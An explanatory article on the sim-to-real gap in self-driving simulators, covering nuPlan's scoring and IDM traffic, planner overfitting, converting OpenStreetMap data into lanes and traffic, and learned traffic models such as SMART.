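# Sim-to-real gap and planner overfitting in driving simulators built from public map data

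## How closed-loop driving simulation works and how it can mislead

A driving simulator is a program that moves a virtual vehicle along virtual roads among virtual traffic. Developers of self-driving cars use simulators to train and test the planner, the part of the system that decides where the vehicle goes next, given the road and the other road users. Real test drives are slow and expensive, and some of the situations that matter most, such as a child running into the street, are too dangerous to stage.

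Most research simulators get their roads from driving datasets. To make one, a company sends out cars with cameras and laser scanners, records what happens around them, and publishes the recordings with a detailed map of the streets they drove. These simulators therefore cover only the areas that were recorded. OpenStreetMap, a world map edited by volunteers, covers a much larger area. A simulator can use its roads and add simulated cars, so that a planner can be trained in a town where nobody has recorded any driving.

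What a planner learns in simulation may not carry over to real roads. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between its performance in the two settings. Part of this gap can come from planner overfitting, in which the planner performs well with the particular map, traffic model or scoring rule used in training but not when these change.

### One step of a simulation

Engineers call the vehicle that the planner controls the ego vehicle. Much of the evidence on planners comes from nuPlan, a simulator from the self-driving company Motional. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes the simulator and its dataset of 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore.

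A nuPlan scene starts from a recorded moment and runs for 15 seconds, in steps of a tenth of a second. At each step, the planner receives the recent positions and speeds of nearby road users, the state of the traffic lights, the map and a route. It returns a trajectory, which lists where the ego vehicle should be over the next eight seconds. A controller turns the early part of that trajectory into steering and acceleration, and a vehicle model computes where those commands take the car. nuPlan uses a kinematic bicycle model, which merges each pair of wheels into one and assumes that the tyres never slide sideways. The simulated road users around the ego vehicle, called traffic agents, then move, and the planner receives the updated scene and plans again.

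Simulation is closed-loop when the planner's actions change what it meets next. In open-loop scoring, the recording plays on regardless of what the planner proposes, and the score measures how far the proposal is from the path the human driver took. This can give a worse plan a better score. *Making Progress Measurable* (2026), by the driving research group KE:SAI, gives the example of a recorded drive at 100 km/h. A plan that slows to 70 km/h and stays in its lane differs from the recording by 18.75 m on average, while a plan that keeps its speed and swerves 1.8 m off the road differs by 0.90 m.

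*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) shows the same conflict between open-loop and closed-loop scores on nuPlan. Cutting a simple rule-based planner's maximum acceleration to a tenth of its usual value raised its open-loop score from 38 to 48 out of 100 but lowered its closed-loop score from 77 to 54.

Simulators also differ in the input they give the planner. nuPlan is object-level, meaning it supplies each road user's position and bounding box, the rectangle that marks its outline. A sensor-level simulator renders images, so a test also covers the software that detects other cars in them. CARLA renders synthetic towns, while AlpaSim, the simulator in a 2026 challenge that KE:SAI runs with NVIDIA and OpenDriveLab, renders recorded real streets. Rendering takes far more computing than object-level simulation.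 An OpenStreetMap file contains no pictures of the street, so a simulator that starts from one is most naturally object-level.

### The cars around the ego vehicle

The simplest way to simulate traffic is log replay, in which every other road user repeats its recorded movements whatever the ego vehicle does. This reproduces real behaviour almost perfectly until the planner departs from what the human driver did. If the ego vehicle brakes earlier than the human did, the car behind continues along its recorded path and hits it. Dauner and colleagues describe the result as excessively aggressive traffic.

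Reactive traffic responds to the ego vehicle. In nuPlan the reactive cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), while pedestrians and cyclists still replay the log. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations* (2000), devised the model to reproduce jams on German freeways. It sets a car's acceleration like this:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v / v₀)⁴ − (G / g)²]

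Here a is the maximum acceleration, v the car's speed, v₀ the speed its driver wants, g the gap to the car ahead and G the gap the driver wants. The speed fraction stops the car from accelerating past v₀. The gap fraction makes it brake as g shrinks below G. The desired gap depends on the situation too:

G = g₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

where g₀ is the gap at a standstill, T a time headway in seconds, Δv the speed at which the car is closing on its leader, and b a comfortable braking rate.

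Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) and its driver wants to travel at 15 m/s, with a = 1 m/s², g₀ = 2 m and T = 1.5 s. If the leader drives at the same speed as the car, G is 17 m. The speed fraction is (10/15)⁴, about 0.20. At a gap of 20 m, the gap fraction is (17/20)², about 0.72, which leaves an acceleration of +0.08 m/s², so the car is close to cruising.

Now another car, also at 10 m/s, merges from the next lane, 8 m ahead. An IDM car in nuPlan responds only to the vehicle ahead in its own lane, so the follower keeps accelerating at 0.08 m/s² until the merging car enters that lane. The gap then drops from 20 m to 8 m in a single step. The gap fraction jumps to (17/8)², about 4.52, and the acceleration becomes roughly −3.7 m/s², which is hard braking. The exact figure depends on the settings. The *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based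 Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) lists a standstill gap of 1 m for nuPlan's IDM planner, which makes G 16 m and the acceleration −3.2 m/s².

Hard braking was unnecessary in this scene because the two cars travel at the same speed, so the gap is not shrinking. A human driver might just ease off, or might have noticed the other car drifting over and sped up to block it. The formula has no term for either response, and no reaction time. Treiber and colleagues designed it for a single lane, where a leader never appears from the side, and deliberately left out lane changes.

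A planner that practises among such cars could learn that any gap is big enough, because the car behind always gives way at once when it cuts in. In *When Planners Meet Reality*, Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) report that these cars ignore adjacent lanes and then brake too hard, and warn that planners can exploit this passivity.

IDM cars can also hurt a planner where two lanes join, because they ignore a vehicle alongside until the two share a lane. Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues traced four collisions in nuPlan to this behavior in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024). Hagedorn and colleagues and, separately, *nuPlan-R* (2025) have since replaced nuPlan's IDM cars with models trained on recorded traffic.

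### What the nuPlan score rewards

The nuPlan closed-loop score runs from 0 to 100 and mixes hard failures with graded terms. The documentation in Motional's *nuplan-devkit* sets out the rules:

| What happens in the scene | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| At-fault collision with a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian | Zero |
| At-fault collision with an object such as a cone | Half; zero if there are several |
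| A corner of the car leaves the drivable area by more than 0.3 m | Zero |
| Driving against the traffic flow within one second | Half above 2 m; zero above 6 m |
| Less than 20% of the human driver's progress | Zero |
| Time to collision stays above 0.95 s | Weight 5 |
| Progress relative to the human driver | Weight 5 |
| Keeping to the speed limit | Weight 4 |
| Comfort (limits on acceleration, jerk and turning) | Weight 2 |

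The simulator averages the weighted terms and multiplies the result by the penalties. If a planner covers 80% of the human driver's distance, keeps clear of other road users and obeys the speed limit, but brakes once too sharply for comfort, it scores (5 + 0.8 × 5 + 4 + 0) / 16, or 81 out of 100. If it also drives 3 m against the flow of traffic within a second, its score falls to 41, and if it runs into the back of a moving car, it scores 0.

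Only at-fault collisions count against the planner, so it is not penalized when a moving car hits the ego vehicle from behind. Dauner and colleagues explain that nuPlan needs this exemption because most of its traffic cannot react, and it would be unfair to blame a planner when a replayed car drives into it. But the exemption still applies when the traffic does react.

In the merge above, the follower's hard braking therefore does not lower the planner's score, since the comfort term covers only the ego vehicle and the time-to-collision term leaves out cars approaching from behind. Even a rear-end crash would not lower it. Only side contact while the ego vehicle straddles the lane line would bring the score to zero. A planner that optimised this score among IDM cars would gain little by driving considerately.

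Researchers mostly report the score on Val14, a set of 1,118 nuPlan scenes that Dauner and colleagues drew from 14 types of mostly routine driving. Others have tried to beat the score of the group's own planner, PDM-Closed, the rule-based core of the entry that won the 2023 nuPlan challenge. PDM-Closed, which cannot change lanes, finds the centre line of the route and generates 15 candidate trajectories by running IDM at five target speeds and three sideways offsets. It simulates each candidate for four seconds, scores it with a function closely modelled on nuPlan's own metrics, and follows the best one.

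With IDM traffic, PDM-Closed scored 92 on Val14 and the human drivers' recorded trajectories scored 80. With log replay, the scores were 93 and 94. The recordings probably scored lower with IDM traffic because they cannot adapt to IDM cars, which move differently from the real ones, so the gap is poor evidence that PDM-Closed drives better than people. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* that lane following with collision checks is nearly enough to solve Val14.

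Low scores on Val14 can also be misleading. Hallgarten and colleagues looked at the 51 scenes where PDM-Closed scored below 60. In 20, the simulation had failed, for instance by starting the ego vehicle off the road or making an object appear right in front of it. In eight more, IDM cars behaved dangerously, for example by running a red light. None of the 51 scenes tested a lane change that depended on other drivers.

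In response, they built InterPlan by altering 80 nuPlan scenes by hand to include crash sites, construction zones, jaywalkers, parked cars that block the way, and required lane changes in light, medium and dense traffic. PDM-Closed still ranked first among the existing planners, but it scored 42. In the lane-change scenes it scored about 62 without ever reaching the required lane. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) derives a further 80 rare scenes from InterPlan.

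The other large source of scenes is the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021) released in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*. It contains more than 100,000 clips of 20 seconds each from six US cities, with lane-level maps. They selected the clips by searching a much larger archive for merges, unprotected turns and other interactions. They intended the dataset for motion prediction, and later groups used its clips as starting points for closed-loop simulation.

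### How planners learn

PDM-Closed follows hand-written rules. A learned planner instead uses a policy, which is a function with many adjustable parameters that turns an observation into a driving action. Most policies are trained in one of two ways.

Imitation learning fits the policy to recorded human driving, but its errors compound in closed loop. A small steering error puts the ego vehicle somewhere no recorded driver went, so the policy has no example to follow and its next output is a little worse. Dauner and colleagues show a planner that predicts the human path well, then extrapolates its own mistakes and leaves the road. In their 2023 comparison, the best imitation planner scored 72 on Val14 with reactive traffic, below the 77 of a planner that simply followed the IDM formula.

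In reinforcement learning, the policy learns by trial and error in the simulator. It receives a reward, for example for making progress without crashing, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. The usual algorithm in this field is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It collects a batch of simulated driving and estimates whether each action turned out better or worse than the policy's average from that situation. It then makes the better actions more likely and the worse ones less likely, and limits how much a large change in these probabilities can improve the training objective in one update.

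PPO needs a great deal of simulated driving. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) used it to train a planner on 300 million samples in CARLA and 500 million in nuPlan. They found that as batches grew, PPO failed under a popular reward that sums many separate terms but kept improving under a simple one.

A policy trained this way encounters the situations its own errors create, so it practises recovering from them. But it learns about other drivers from the simulator. According to Hagedorn and colleagues, the nuPlan version of CaRL trained among cars controlled by IDM. In self-play, copies of the policy also drive the other vehicles, so the traffic behaves differently from IDM traffic but is still simulated.

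### Where simulation and road differ

The sim-to-real gap has at least five parts. The first is the map, because the others build on it. The nuPlan and Waymo maps are lane-level, meaning they give each lane's centre line, edges, direction and connections. Plain OpenStreetMap data usually does not, so a simulator has to infer them. With IDM traffic, a misplaced centre line would make both the map and the traffic wrong, because IDM cars steer along the centre lines.

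The simulator also needs initial traffic, meaning the other vehicles' starting positions and speeds. nuPlan takes these from the recording. On an unrecorded road, someone has to invent them, much as Hallgarten and colleagues did for InterPlan's lane-change scenes by placing cars at random along each lane and setting the density by hand. A scene that starts realistically can still become unrealistic within seconds if the other cars follow a poor behavior model.

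Simulated vehicle dynamics can also differ from real ones. A bicycle model without tyre slip describes gentle driving on dry roads fairly well, but it describes an emergency swerve less accurately. nuPlan's controller also introduces error. Dauner and colleagues report that it sometimes drifts off the trajectory it should follow, which is one reason even the recorded human drivers score below 100.

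The last part is perception. An object-level simulator gives the planner the position of every object, whereas a real car has to estimate it. Karnchanachari and colleagues added noise to the position and size of the simulated road users. They set the noise level by comparing live detections with cleaned-up ones. The score of UrbanDriver, an imitation planner, fell only from 0.67 to 0.64 on their scale of 0 to 1. This is somewhat reassuring, but the test didn't include missed detections, such as when a real perception system fails to detect a cyclist at all.

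### What a planner can overfit to

A planner would face a sim-to-real gap even if it had not overfitted to the simulator. It can also overfit to the map, the traffic model or the scoring rule, which is a separate problem that adds to the gap.

Karnchanachari and colleagues trained UrbanDriver on Las Vegas alone and tested it in all four nuPlan cities, using nuPlan's hand-annotated maps. With reactive traffic, it scored 0.57 in Las Vegas, 0.50 in Boston, 0.32 in Pittsburgh and 0.18 in Singapore. Singapore is an extreme case because traffic there drives on the left, but the average score in Boston and Pittsburgh is still 28% below the Las Vegas score. The cities differ in more than street layout. Pittsburgh drivers, for example, have their own customs about who goes first at a left turn, so the experiment gives only a rough upper bound on the effect of the map. It did not test a planner trained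 on OpenStreetMap roads, so whether one would lose more or less has to be inferred.

Overfitting to the traffic model means relying on behaviour that only the simulated cars show, such as a following car that always brakes. Karnchanachari and colleagues suspected something similar in a planner that drives by IDM among IDM cars, and wrote that the shared assumptions may give it an "unfair advantage". Their results do not settle the question, because cars that make way help other planners too. The IDM planner's score rose from 0.73 with log replay to 0.76 with IDM traffic, but the score of a planner that only drives straight ahead at a constant speed rose more, from 0.32 to 0.37. Distelzweig and colleagues point out that the risk is larger for reinforcement learning, because the policy is trained with one traffic model throughout and often tested with the same one.

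PDM-Closed is fitted to the scoring rule even though it was never trained, because its designers wrote a close copy of the nuPlan metrics, including their weights, into the planner. A reinforcement learner can become fitted to the rule through training if its reward resembles the benchmark's score. To distinguish this kind of overfitting from overfitting to the scenes or the simulated traffic, an experiment has to change one of these and hold the others fixed. PDM-Closed's drop from 92 on Val14 to 42 on InterPlan does not distinguish them, because Hallgarten and colleagues changed the scenes, made some of the traffic more assertive, and added lane changes and obstacles to the scoring rule all at once.

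## Building a simulated road network and its traffic from OpenStreetMap

OpenStreetMap stores a street as a line with labels, so conversion software has to work out the lanes, mostly from default values and rules of thumb. The map also has no traffic data, so the simulator's builders must estimate how many cars use each road and where they are going.

### From lines to lanes

An OpenStreetMap file consists of nodes, ways and relations. A node is a point with a latitude and a longitude. A way is an ordered list of nodes, and for an undivided street it usually runs down the middle of the road. A relation links several of these records, for example to ban a left turn from one street into another. Volunteers describe the records with tags, which are pairs such as highway=residential or maxspeed=30. ("Highway" here covers every kind of road.)

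Netconvert is a widely used converter in SUMO (Simulation of Urban Mobility), an open-source traffic simulator. According to SUMO's import guide, *OpenStreetMap*, netconvert projects the coordinates onto a flat grid and keeps the ways tagged as roads, railways or waterways. It cuts each way into pieces at every intersection and turns a two-way street into two sets of pieces, one for each direction.

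Each piece then needs a lane count and a speed limit. If a mapper has tagged these, netconvert uses the tags. Otherwise it looks up the type of road in a file of defaults called a typemap. According to SUMO's tutorial *Import from OpenStreetMap*, this file sets the speed limit, the number of lanes, the priority, whether the road is one-way and which vehicles may use it. SUMO's developers caution that the defaults are ad hoc and "not yet verified". The standard file suits rural roads and motorways, so a user simulating a town has to load a second file that changes the default speeds to urban ones, such as 50 km/h.

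A wrong default can affect a whole city at once. In a thread on SUMO's user mailing list, *strange behavior on importing from OpenstreetMap*, the problem came from running a newer converter with an older typemap. Older versions of SUMO treated a road type as two-way unless the typemap specified otherwise, while newer versions treat it as one-way, so every street without a one-way tag received the wrong default. Left-hand traffic also has to be switched on, or the simulated cars in London drive on the right.

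### Junctions, signals and priority

Junctions require the most guesswork. OpenStreetMap usually represents a junction as a single node, with no record of the curves that cars follow through it. netconvert guesses which incoming lane leads to which outgoing lane, and by default the only map data it uses for this is the list of banned turns. With an extra option, it also uses turn arrows recorded in the map. But if only some lanes of a road have recorded arrows, it treats the others as straight-ahead lanes, which may be wrong.

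The converter for CommonRoad, a set of benchmark scenarios for motion planners, splits each road into lanes. It then removes the part of each lane within a certain radius of the junction node and connects the remaining ends. The radius therefore determines the size of the junction and where cars start to turn.

When a lawn or a tram line separates the two directions of a street, OpenStreetMap has a separate way for each, so a crossing with another street appears as two junctions a few metres apart. netconvert can merge these junctions automatically, but it sometimes merges junctions that should stay separate and cannot resolve the most complicated ones. The short stretches of road between unmerged junctions can cause jams and even deadlocks. A planner trained on such a network would spend time in queues caused only by the conversion.

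Traffic signals also need interpretation, because mappers often put the signal on a node ahead of the junction and leave the junction itself unmarked. netconvert can infer that signals control the junction, but by default only if every incoming road has such a node within 25 m, so a single service road without one prevents this inference. It also has to generate the signal timings without data on local traffic. According to CARLA's documentation, signal data varies in quality by region and may be missing altogether. As a workaround, CARLA's converter has a setting that puts traffic lights at every junction. Where there are no signals, SUMO relies on the default priority of each road type to determine who gives way.

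### Formats, and a street with two lanes

The last step of the conversion writes the roads in a format the chosen simulator can read. SUMO has its own network format. CARLA reads OpenDRIVE, which describes lanes as strips alongside a reference line. CARLA's *Generate maps with OpenStreetMap* documents a built-in converter with a default lane width of 4 m. CommonRoad uses lanelets, short pieces of lane with a left and a right boundary. Its converter also adds traffic lights and turning lanes at intersections that the OpenStreetMap file lacks.

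Suppose a street is tagged highway=secondary and lanes=2, with no width, turn lanes or stop lines, and meets a similar street at a crossroads. The converter must first divide the two lanes between the directions. OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Key:lanes* defines the number as the total for both directions and advises splitting an even total equally, which gives one lane each way. But the page warns that mappers widely misuse the tag to count the lanes in each direction, in which case the real street has four lanes.

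The road is 8 m wide because CARLA defaults to 4 m per lane. If the real lanes are 3 m wide, a car that is 2 m wide has 1 m of clearance on each side in the simulator but only 0.5 m on the street. A planner could learn to drift within its lane in a way that causes no problems in the simulator but does on the real road.

A real street may widen near an intersection to make room for a left-turn lane. According to the OpenStreetMap wiki, many ways are tagged only with the number of through lanes over a longer stretch, so users of the data should mostly treat the tag as a minimum. Without other information, the converter creates a single approach lane for left turns, right turns and through traffic. In the simulator, a car waiting to turn left then blocks everyone behind it, whereas on the real street the others would drive past. The planner also gets no practice at moving into a turn lane in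 time.

The file doesn't specify where cars should stop. The obvious place is the end of the converted lane, whose position depends on how far the converter cuts the lanes back from the junction node. If it cuts them 5 m too far back, simulated cars wait about one car length behind the real stop line and have further to travel before they clear the junction.

If the lanes tag is missing as well, the wiki suggests assuming two lanes for an ordinary two-way street, from residential to primary, and one for a service road. Neither the wiki nor SUMO's guide gives an error rate for any of these guesses, and the guide lists network quality among the subjects it has yet to cover. *Low Fidelity Digital Twin for Automated Driving Systems* (Vlasak, Klapálek and colleagues, 2024) reports that people still have to revise converted maps by hand because detailed OpenStreetMap data produces so many special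 cases. It describes importing a map into CARLA as half an hour of processing with "a dubious result". The paper's generator avoids most special cases by assuming that every road has two lanes of fixed width. This makes the conversion dependable but removes much of the variety that makes real streets hard to drive.

### Putting traffic on the map

To fill a road network with traffic, a simulator needs travel demand, meaning how many vehicles set out, when, and between which places. In SUMO, a user can have a script generate random trips or can specify pairs of origins and destinations. Setting this up takes expertise. *Decoupled Intelligence* (Li and Ke, 2026) describes a team of language-model agents that does the work. One agent downloads and converts the map, another creates the demand, and others run the simulation and analyse the results. On the hardest of the paper's 30 tasks, such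 as closing a lane before adding traffic, the team succeeded 90% of the time and took about eight seconds, compared with 70% and 41 seconds for a single agent. A task counted as a success if the simulation ran without errors, so the experiment did not test whether real drivers make those trips.

*TeraSim-World* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) bases traffic demand on measurements. The system takes any coordinate on Earth and generates traffic and camera video for that place. It fetches from OpenStreetMap either all roads within a chosen radius of a point, all roads of a certain kind in a named city (such as roundabouts in Chicago), or the route between an origin and a destination. It then converts the map to the format of SUMO, OpenDRIVE or the Waymo dataset.

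The map format also determines which traffic models are available. On SUMO and OpenDRIVE maps, cars follow the rule-based models built into SUMO and CARLA. On Waymo-format maps, they can instead follow SMART or VBD, two models trained on recorded driving and designed for Waymo's lane-level maps. Here, those models run on lanes that were partly guessed during conversion, and Wang and colleagues did not test how this affects the traffic.

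For demand, the system queries the navigation company TomTom, which reports two speeds for each road segment: the current one and the free-flow speed, at which cars travel when the road is clear. Wang and colleagues suggest converting these into a traffic density with a standard model such as the Greenshields relation. It assumes that speed falls in a straight line as the road fills up:

v = v_f × (1 − k / k_j)

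Here v is the observed speed, v_f the free-flow speed, k the density in vehicles per kilometre, and k_j the jam density, at which traffic stands still. Solving for the density gives:

k = k_j × (1 − v / v_f)

If a street has a free-flow speed of 50 km/h, an observed speed of 30 km/h and a jam density of 140 vehicles per kilometre, its density is 140 × (1 − 30/50), or 56 vehicles per kilometre. The simulator would place about 11 cars in each lane of a 200 m block.

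The estimate is sensitive to its inputs. If the observed speed were 35 km/h, it would fall by a quarter, to 42 vehicles per kilometre. A jam density of 120 vehicles per kilometre would instead give 48. The formula is of little use in light traffic. An observed speed of 48 km/h gives about 6 vehicles per kilometre, 50 km/h gives zero, and 52 km/h gives a negative density.

A larger problem is that, under the formula, every loss of speed counts as crowding. Cars may average 30 km/h on a city street with little traffic because of a red light, heavy rain or a delivery van in the way. A speed reading cannot distinguish these cases from crowding, but a traffic count could, because the number of vehicles passing per hour equals density times speed. At 56 vehicles per kilometre and 30 km/h, 1,680 vehicles should pass in an hour. If a roadside counter registered only 600, the true density would be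 20 vehicles per kilometre. Wang and colleagues give no parameter values for the relation and do not compare its output with counts.

Map errors also cause errors in the simulated traffic. A jam density of 140 cars per km allows about 7 m per stationary car, which is reasonable for one lane, so the simulator has to multiply the estimate by the number of lanes. If the map shows two lanes where the real street has four, the simulated street gets half the cars it should.

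The simulated cars may not drive at the speed the builder assumed when placing them. At 56 vehicles per kilometre, 5 m long cars have gaps of about 13 m between them. With those gaps, IDM cars with a desired speed of 50 km/h, and the 2 m standstill gap and 1.5 s headway from the earlier example, would settle at about 25 km/h. To make them drive at 30 km/h, the builder would have to lower the density to about 49 vehicles per kilometre. The builder therefore needs to adjust the demand to whichever traffic model will move the cars.

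Finally, density does not determine where each car starts. Eleven cars on a 200 m block could be evenly spaced, or most of them could be waiting at a red light with open road behind them. A merging planner would find only gaps of about 13 m in the first case and one very long gap in the second. A builder can place cars at random, or let them enter at the edges of the map and run the simulation until the streets fill up. The second method at least forms queues where the simulated signals and junctions would produce them. Neither method provides real drivers' destinations, which determine how many turn at each junction.

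TeraSim-World also has a module that makes some road users run red lights, cut in or fail to yield, at rates based on crash statistics. OpenStreetMap lacks street pictures, so to render the scene, the system downloads Google Street View images in six directions and has GPT-4o describe the buildings and vegetation in them. It then passes the descriptions, the simulated movements and the map to Cosmos-Drive, a video generator from NVIDIA, which may well invent details that the street doesn't have. The clips last about 5 seconds for the front camera and 2.4 seconds for all six cameras.

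Wang and colleagues show that the same pipeline runs in very different places, with examples from Ann Arbor, Chicago, San Diego, Arizona, Paris and Rossfeld in Germany. They leave closed-loop testing to future work, so no planner has driven in the simulation.

### Generating roads from scratch

Researchers wanted unfamiliar towns for testing well before TeraSim-World. In *Real2sim* (2020), a machine learning group at Oxford built a pipeline that automatically turned OpenStreetMap data into new towns for driving simulators. The group built it because existing benchmarks could not properly measure how well a driving system generalises, partly due to the expense of recording real data. It was an early attempt to convert whole towns, and the later systems have the same purpose.

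Another option is to generate new roads instead of converting real ones. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoadWeaver*, trained a generator on about 58,000 OpenStreetMap road networks, each covering roughly 2 km by 2 km, from 144 cities. A neural network first draws a rough skeleton of main roads, which the user can steer towards a grid, a radial plan or a more irregular layout. A rule-based procedure then grows local roads outward from the skeleton, roughly following the directions of nearby roads. The last stage assigns lanes, draws their boundaries, adds connecting lanes at junctions and repairs any that fail to join up.

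Generating a complete map takes 1.4 to 3.5 seconds. Lane ends that should meet are 0.24 m apart on average, compared with 4.3 to 8.2 m for three earlier generators. 100 generated maps were imported into the Tactics2D simulator without manual editing, and ten routes were requested on each. The route planner found a valid path for 98.7% of requests.

RoadWeaver avoids several of the faults described above because it generates lanes and junctions together, so it does not have to guess how a real junction is laid out. But its tests only check whether the map is consistent, and a consistent map can still be unlike any real town. For instance, Li and colleagues count fewer dead ends as better, although many real suburbs have a lot of them. The lane layouts also can't be more realistic than the rules that assign them, because the OpenStreetMap networks RoadWeaver learned from often lack that detail.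 These limits may matter little for training if the roads are varied enough, but an invented map can't replace a converted one for testing a car that will drive in a particular town. Li and colleagues have not yet run a planner or traffic on their maps, so it is not known whether the variety helps.

### How planners do on OpenStreetMap lanes

In *Dash2Sim*, Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026) ran planners on OpenStreetMap lanes in road work zones. These zones also trouble commercial robotaxis, and in 2026 Waymo recalled about 3,900 vehicles after some had driven into freeway construction zones. The researchers built their scenes from dashcam video from 17 US cities. They matched each video's frames with Google Street View images taken at known coordinates to reconstruct the car's path in metres. They then located the other vehicles, the cones and the barriers in three dimensions and placed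 everything on OpenStreetMap lanes inside nuPlan.

Each scene was tested by replaying the human driver's path as if a planner had chosen it. All the drivers had got through without incident, so their paths should score well if the reconstruction and the map are good. Of 4,244 scenes, 2,201 scored above 90 and entered the closed-loop benchmark.

Several things besides OpenStreetMap's errors can lower the score, so the 48% that failed don't measure those errors alone. The Street View matching can misplace a whole scene. In a check on another dataset, the reconstructed paths were 3 to 9 m from their true positions, enough to put a car in the wrong lane. The nuPlan score also penalises hard braking and sharp steering, which drivers sometimes need in a work zone. But the map clearly contributed to the failures. In one scene, OpenStreetMap shows two lanes where the video shows four, possibly because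 the map predates a change to the street. In another, it lacks a slip lane, the curved lane that lets cars turn right without entering the main junction, so a car that follows the real kerb appears to drive off the road. Ghosh and colleagues loosened the off-road rule somewhat to allow for such errors.

The rejected recordings were still useful for training a planner that uses camera images and no map. Before training on work zones, its predicted path was 1.39 m from the human's on average. Training on 2,043 rejected scenes reduced this to 0.85 m, compared with 0.83 m for training on 1,689 accepted scenes. Many of the rejected recordings must therefore have captured the driving reasonably well, and the problem was probably in how they fitted the map or the scoring rule.

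Ghosh and colleagues then tested five planners on 512 of the accepted scenes. PlanTF, Diffusion Planner and the basic version of Pluto are purely learned planners trained on nuPlan data. The hybrid version of Pluto adds a rule-based safety check, and PDM-Closed is the rule-based planner from the 2023 nuPlan challenge. For the main scores, only the lanes along the human driver's route counted as drivable, because cones may close a lane that the map shows as open. The last two columns each change one condition and use log replay for any moving traffic.

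| Planner | Log replay | IDM traffic | Moving traffic removed | All mapped lanes drivable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF (learned) | 17.7 | 18.0 | 18.3 | 22.9 |
| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 24.0 | 31.3 | 32.2 | 30.9 |
| Pluto (learned) | 32.7 | 40.3 | 31.0 | 43.0 |
| PDM-Closed (rule-based) | 53.0 | 53.7 | 56.4 | 57.4 |
| Pluto (hybrid) | 57.5 | 59.7 | 62.2 | 68.8 |

With log replay, PDM-Closed led the purely learned planners by 20 to 35 points. Much of its lead came from caution. It collided in only 2% of scenes but often made little progress because it cannot change lanes. In a scene from Charlotte, passing a parked boom lift required briefly entering the opposing lane, and PDM-Closed stopped behind the cones. Diffusion Planner and the hybrid Pluto pulled out but ended up driving in the wrong lane. Over the whole test, Diffusion Planner collided in 52% of scenes. PlanTF rarely collided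 but also made little progress.

Removing all moving traffic changed most scores by less than five points, and the learned planner Pluto did slightly worse without it. The exception was Diffusion Planner, whose score rose by eight points, though it still hit something in 36% of scenes. Most of the failures would therefore have occurred without moving traffic, so a better model of the other drivers could have helped only a little in these scenes.

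Ghosh and colleagues conclude that work-zone layout is the main difficulty. The experiment supports this, but "layout" here covers both the cones on the street and the lanes on the map. Compared with nuPlan's usual tests, the planners faced temporary barriers, OpenStreetMap lanes instead of surveyed ones, and a narrower drivable area, all at once. The narrower area explains only part of the low scores, since counting every mapped lane as drivable raised them by 4 to 11 points. Separating the effects of the barriers and the OpenStreetMap lanes would require running the same planners on ordinary streets with OpenStreetMap lanes, or in work zones with surveyed maps.

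The selection of scenes limits how far map errors can explain poor planner scores. In every selected scene, the human's path had scored above 90 on the same OpenStreetMap lanes, at least with all mapped lanes drivable, so good driving was possible on the map. The map could still mislead a planner that steers by the centre lines, as PDM-Closed does. Because the selection removed scenes where the map was badly wrong, the benchmark probably understates the trouble OpenStreetMap lanes would cause in a simulator that uses them unchecked.

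Training PlanTF on these scenes from a single city improved its score on all 17 cities, and training it on all 17 brought its score close to Diffusion Planner's. Most of the gain came from more progress along the route. Ghosh and colleagues interpret this as evidence that planners can learn to handle work zones from dashcam recordings. But PlanTF was trained and tested on OpenStreetMap lanes in the same simulator, so it may also have learned the quirks of those lanes. Testing it in work zones with surveyed maps would show how much of the improvement carries over.

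## The case for traffic models learned from recorded human driving

A traffic model determines how the cars in a simulator move. Many researchers want to train it on recordings of people driving. A self-driving car will share the road with human drivers, so they argue that simulated drivers should do what human drivers do, and about as often. Recordings are the most direct evidence of how people drive.

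Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) make this case on behalf of Waymo in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*. They argue that log replay makes other drivers too aggressive and that rule-based models such as IDM make them too accommodating. They want traffic in between, and call it realistic if it matches the full distribution of human behaviour, including bad driving. Some real drivers are distracted, so a poor planner should sometimes crash into one. They have safety testing in mind, in which engineers run a planner through many simulated drives and count the failures. If the simulated drivers are more careful than real ones, the count will be too low.

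Hagedorn and colleagues, who replaced nuPlan's IDM cars with a learned model called SMART, also argue that rule-based traffic needs separate logic for signals, traffic rules and every manoeuvre, and that engineers have to set by hand how small a gap a driver will accept. A learned model can pick up all of this from one set of recordings, if the recordings contain it.

### How SMART works

*SMART* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) borrows its method from language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. SMART repeatedly predicts the next movement from a fixed vocabulary of movements.

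To build the vocabulary, Wu and colleagues cut recorded paths into half-second pieces, group similar pieces and keep a typical one from each group as a motion token. The version that Hagedorn and colleagues trained for nuPlan has 1,024 tokens. One might stand for moving 5 m straight ahead, and another for moving 4 m while turning slightly left. The software then converts a recorded drive into a sequence of tokens by picking, for each half second, the token that ends closest to the car's real position. Each token starts where the previous one ended, so that rounding errors do not accumulate.

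Similarly, the software cuts the map's lanes into segments of at most 5 m and replaces each with the closest match from a vocabulary of road shapes.

A transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, then predicts each road user's next token from that road user's past tokens, the nearby road tokens and the tokens of other road users within 50 m. It outputs a probability for each token in the vocabulary.

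In training, the correct answer is the token that matches what the recorded driver did next. The penalty for a prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token, so raising p from 0.2 to 0.5 lowers the penalty from 1.61 to 0.69. Over many recordings, the average penalty is lowest when the model gives each token the probability with which people choose it in that kind of situation. If 60% of drivers brake for a merging car and 40% close the gap, the model can represent both actions, whereas a model that predicted one average path would produce a driver who does neither.

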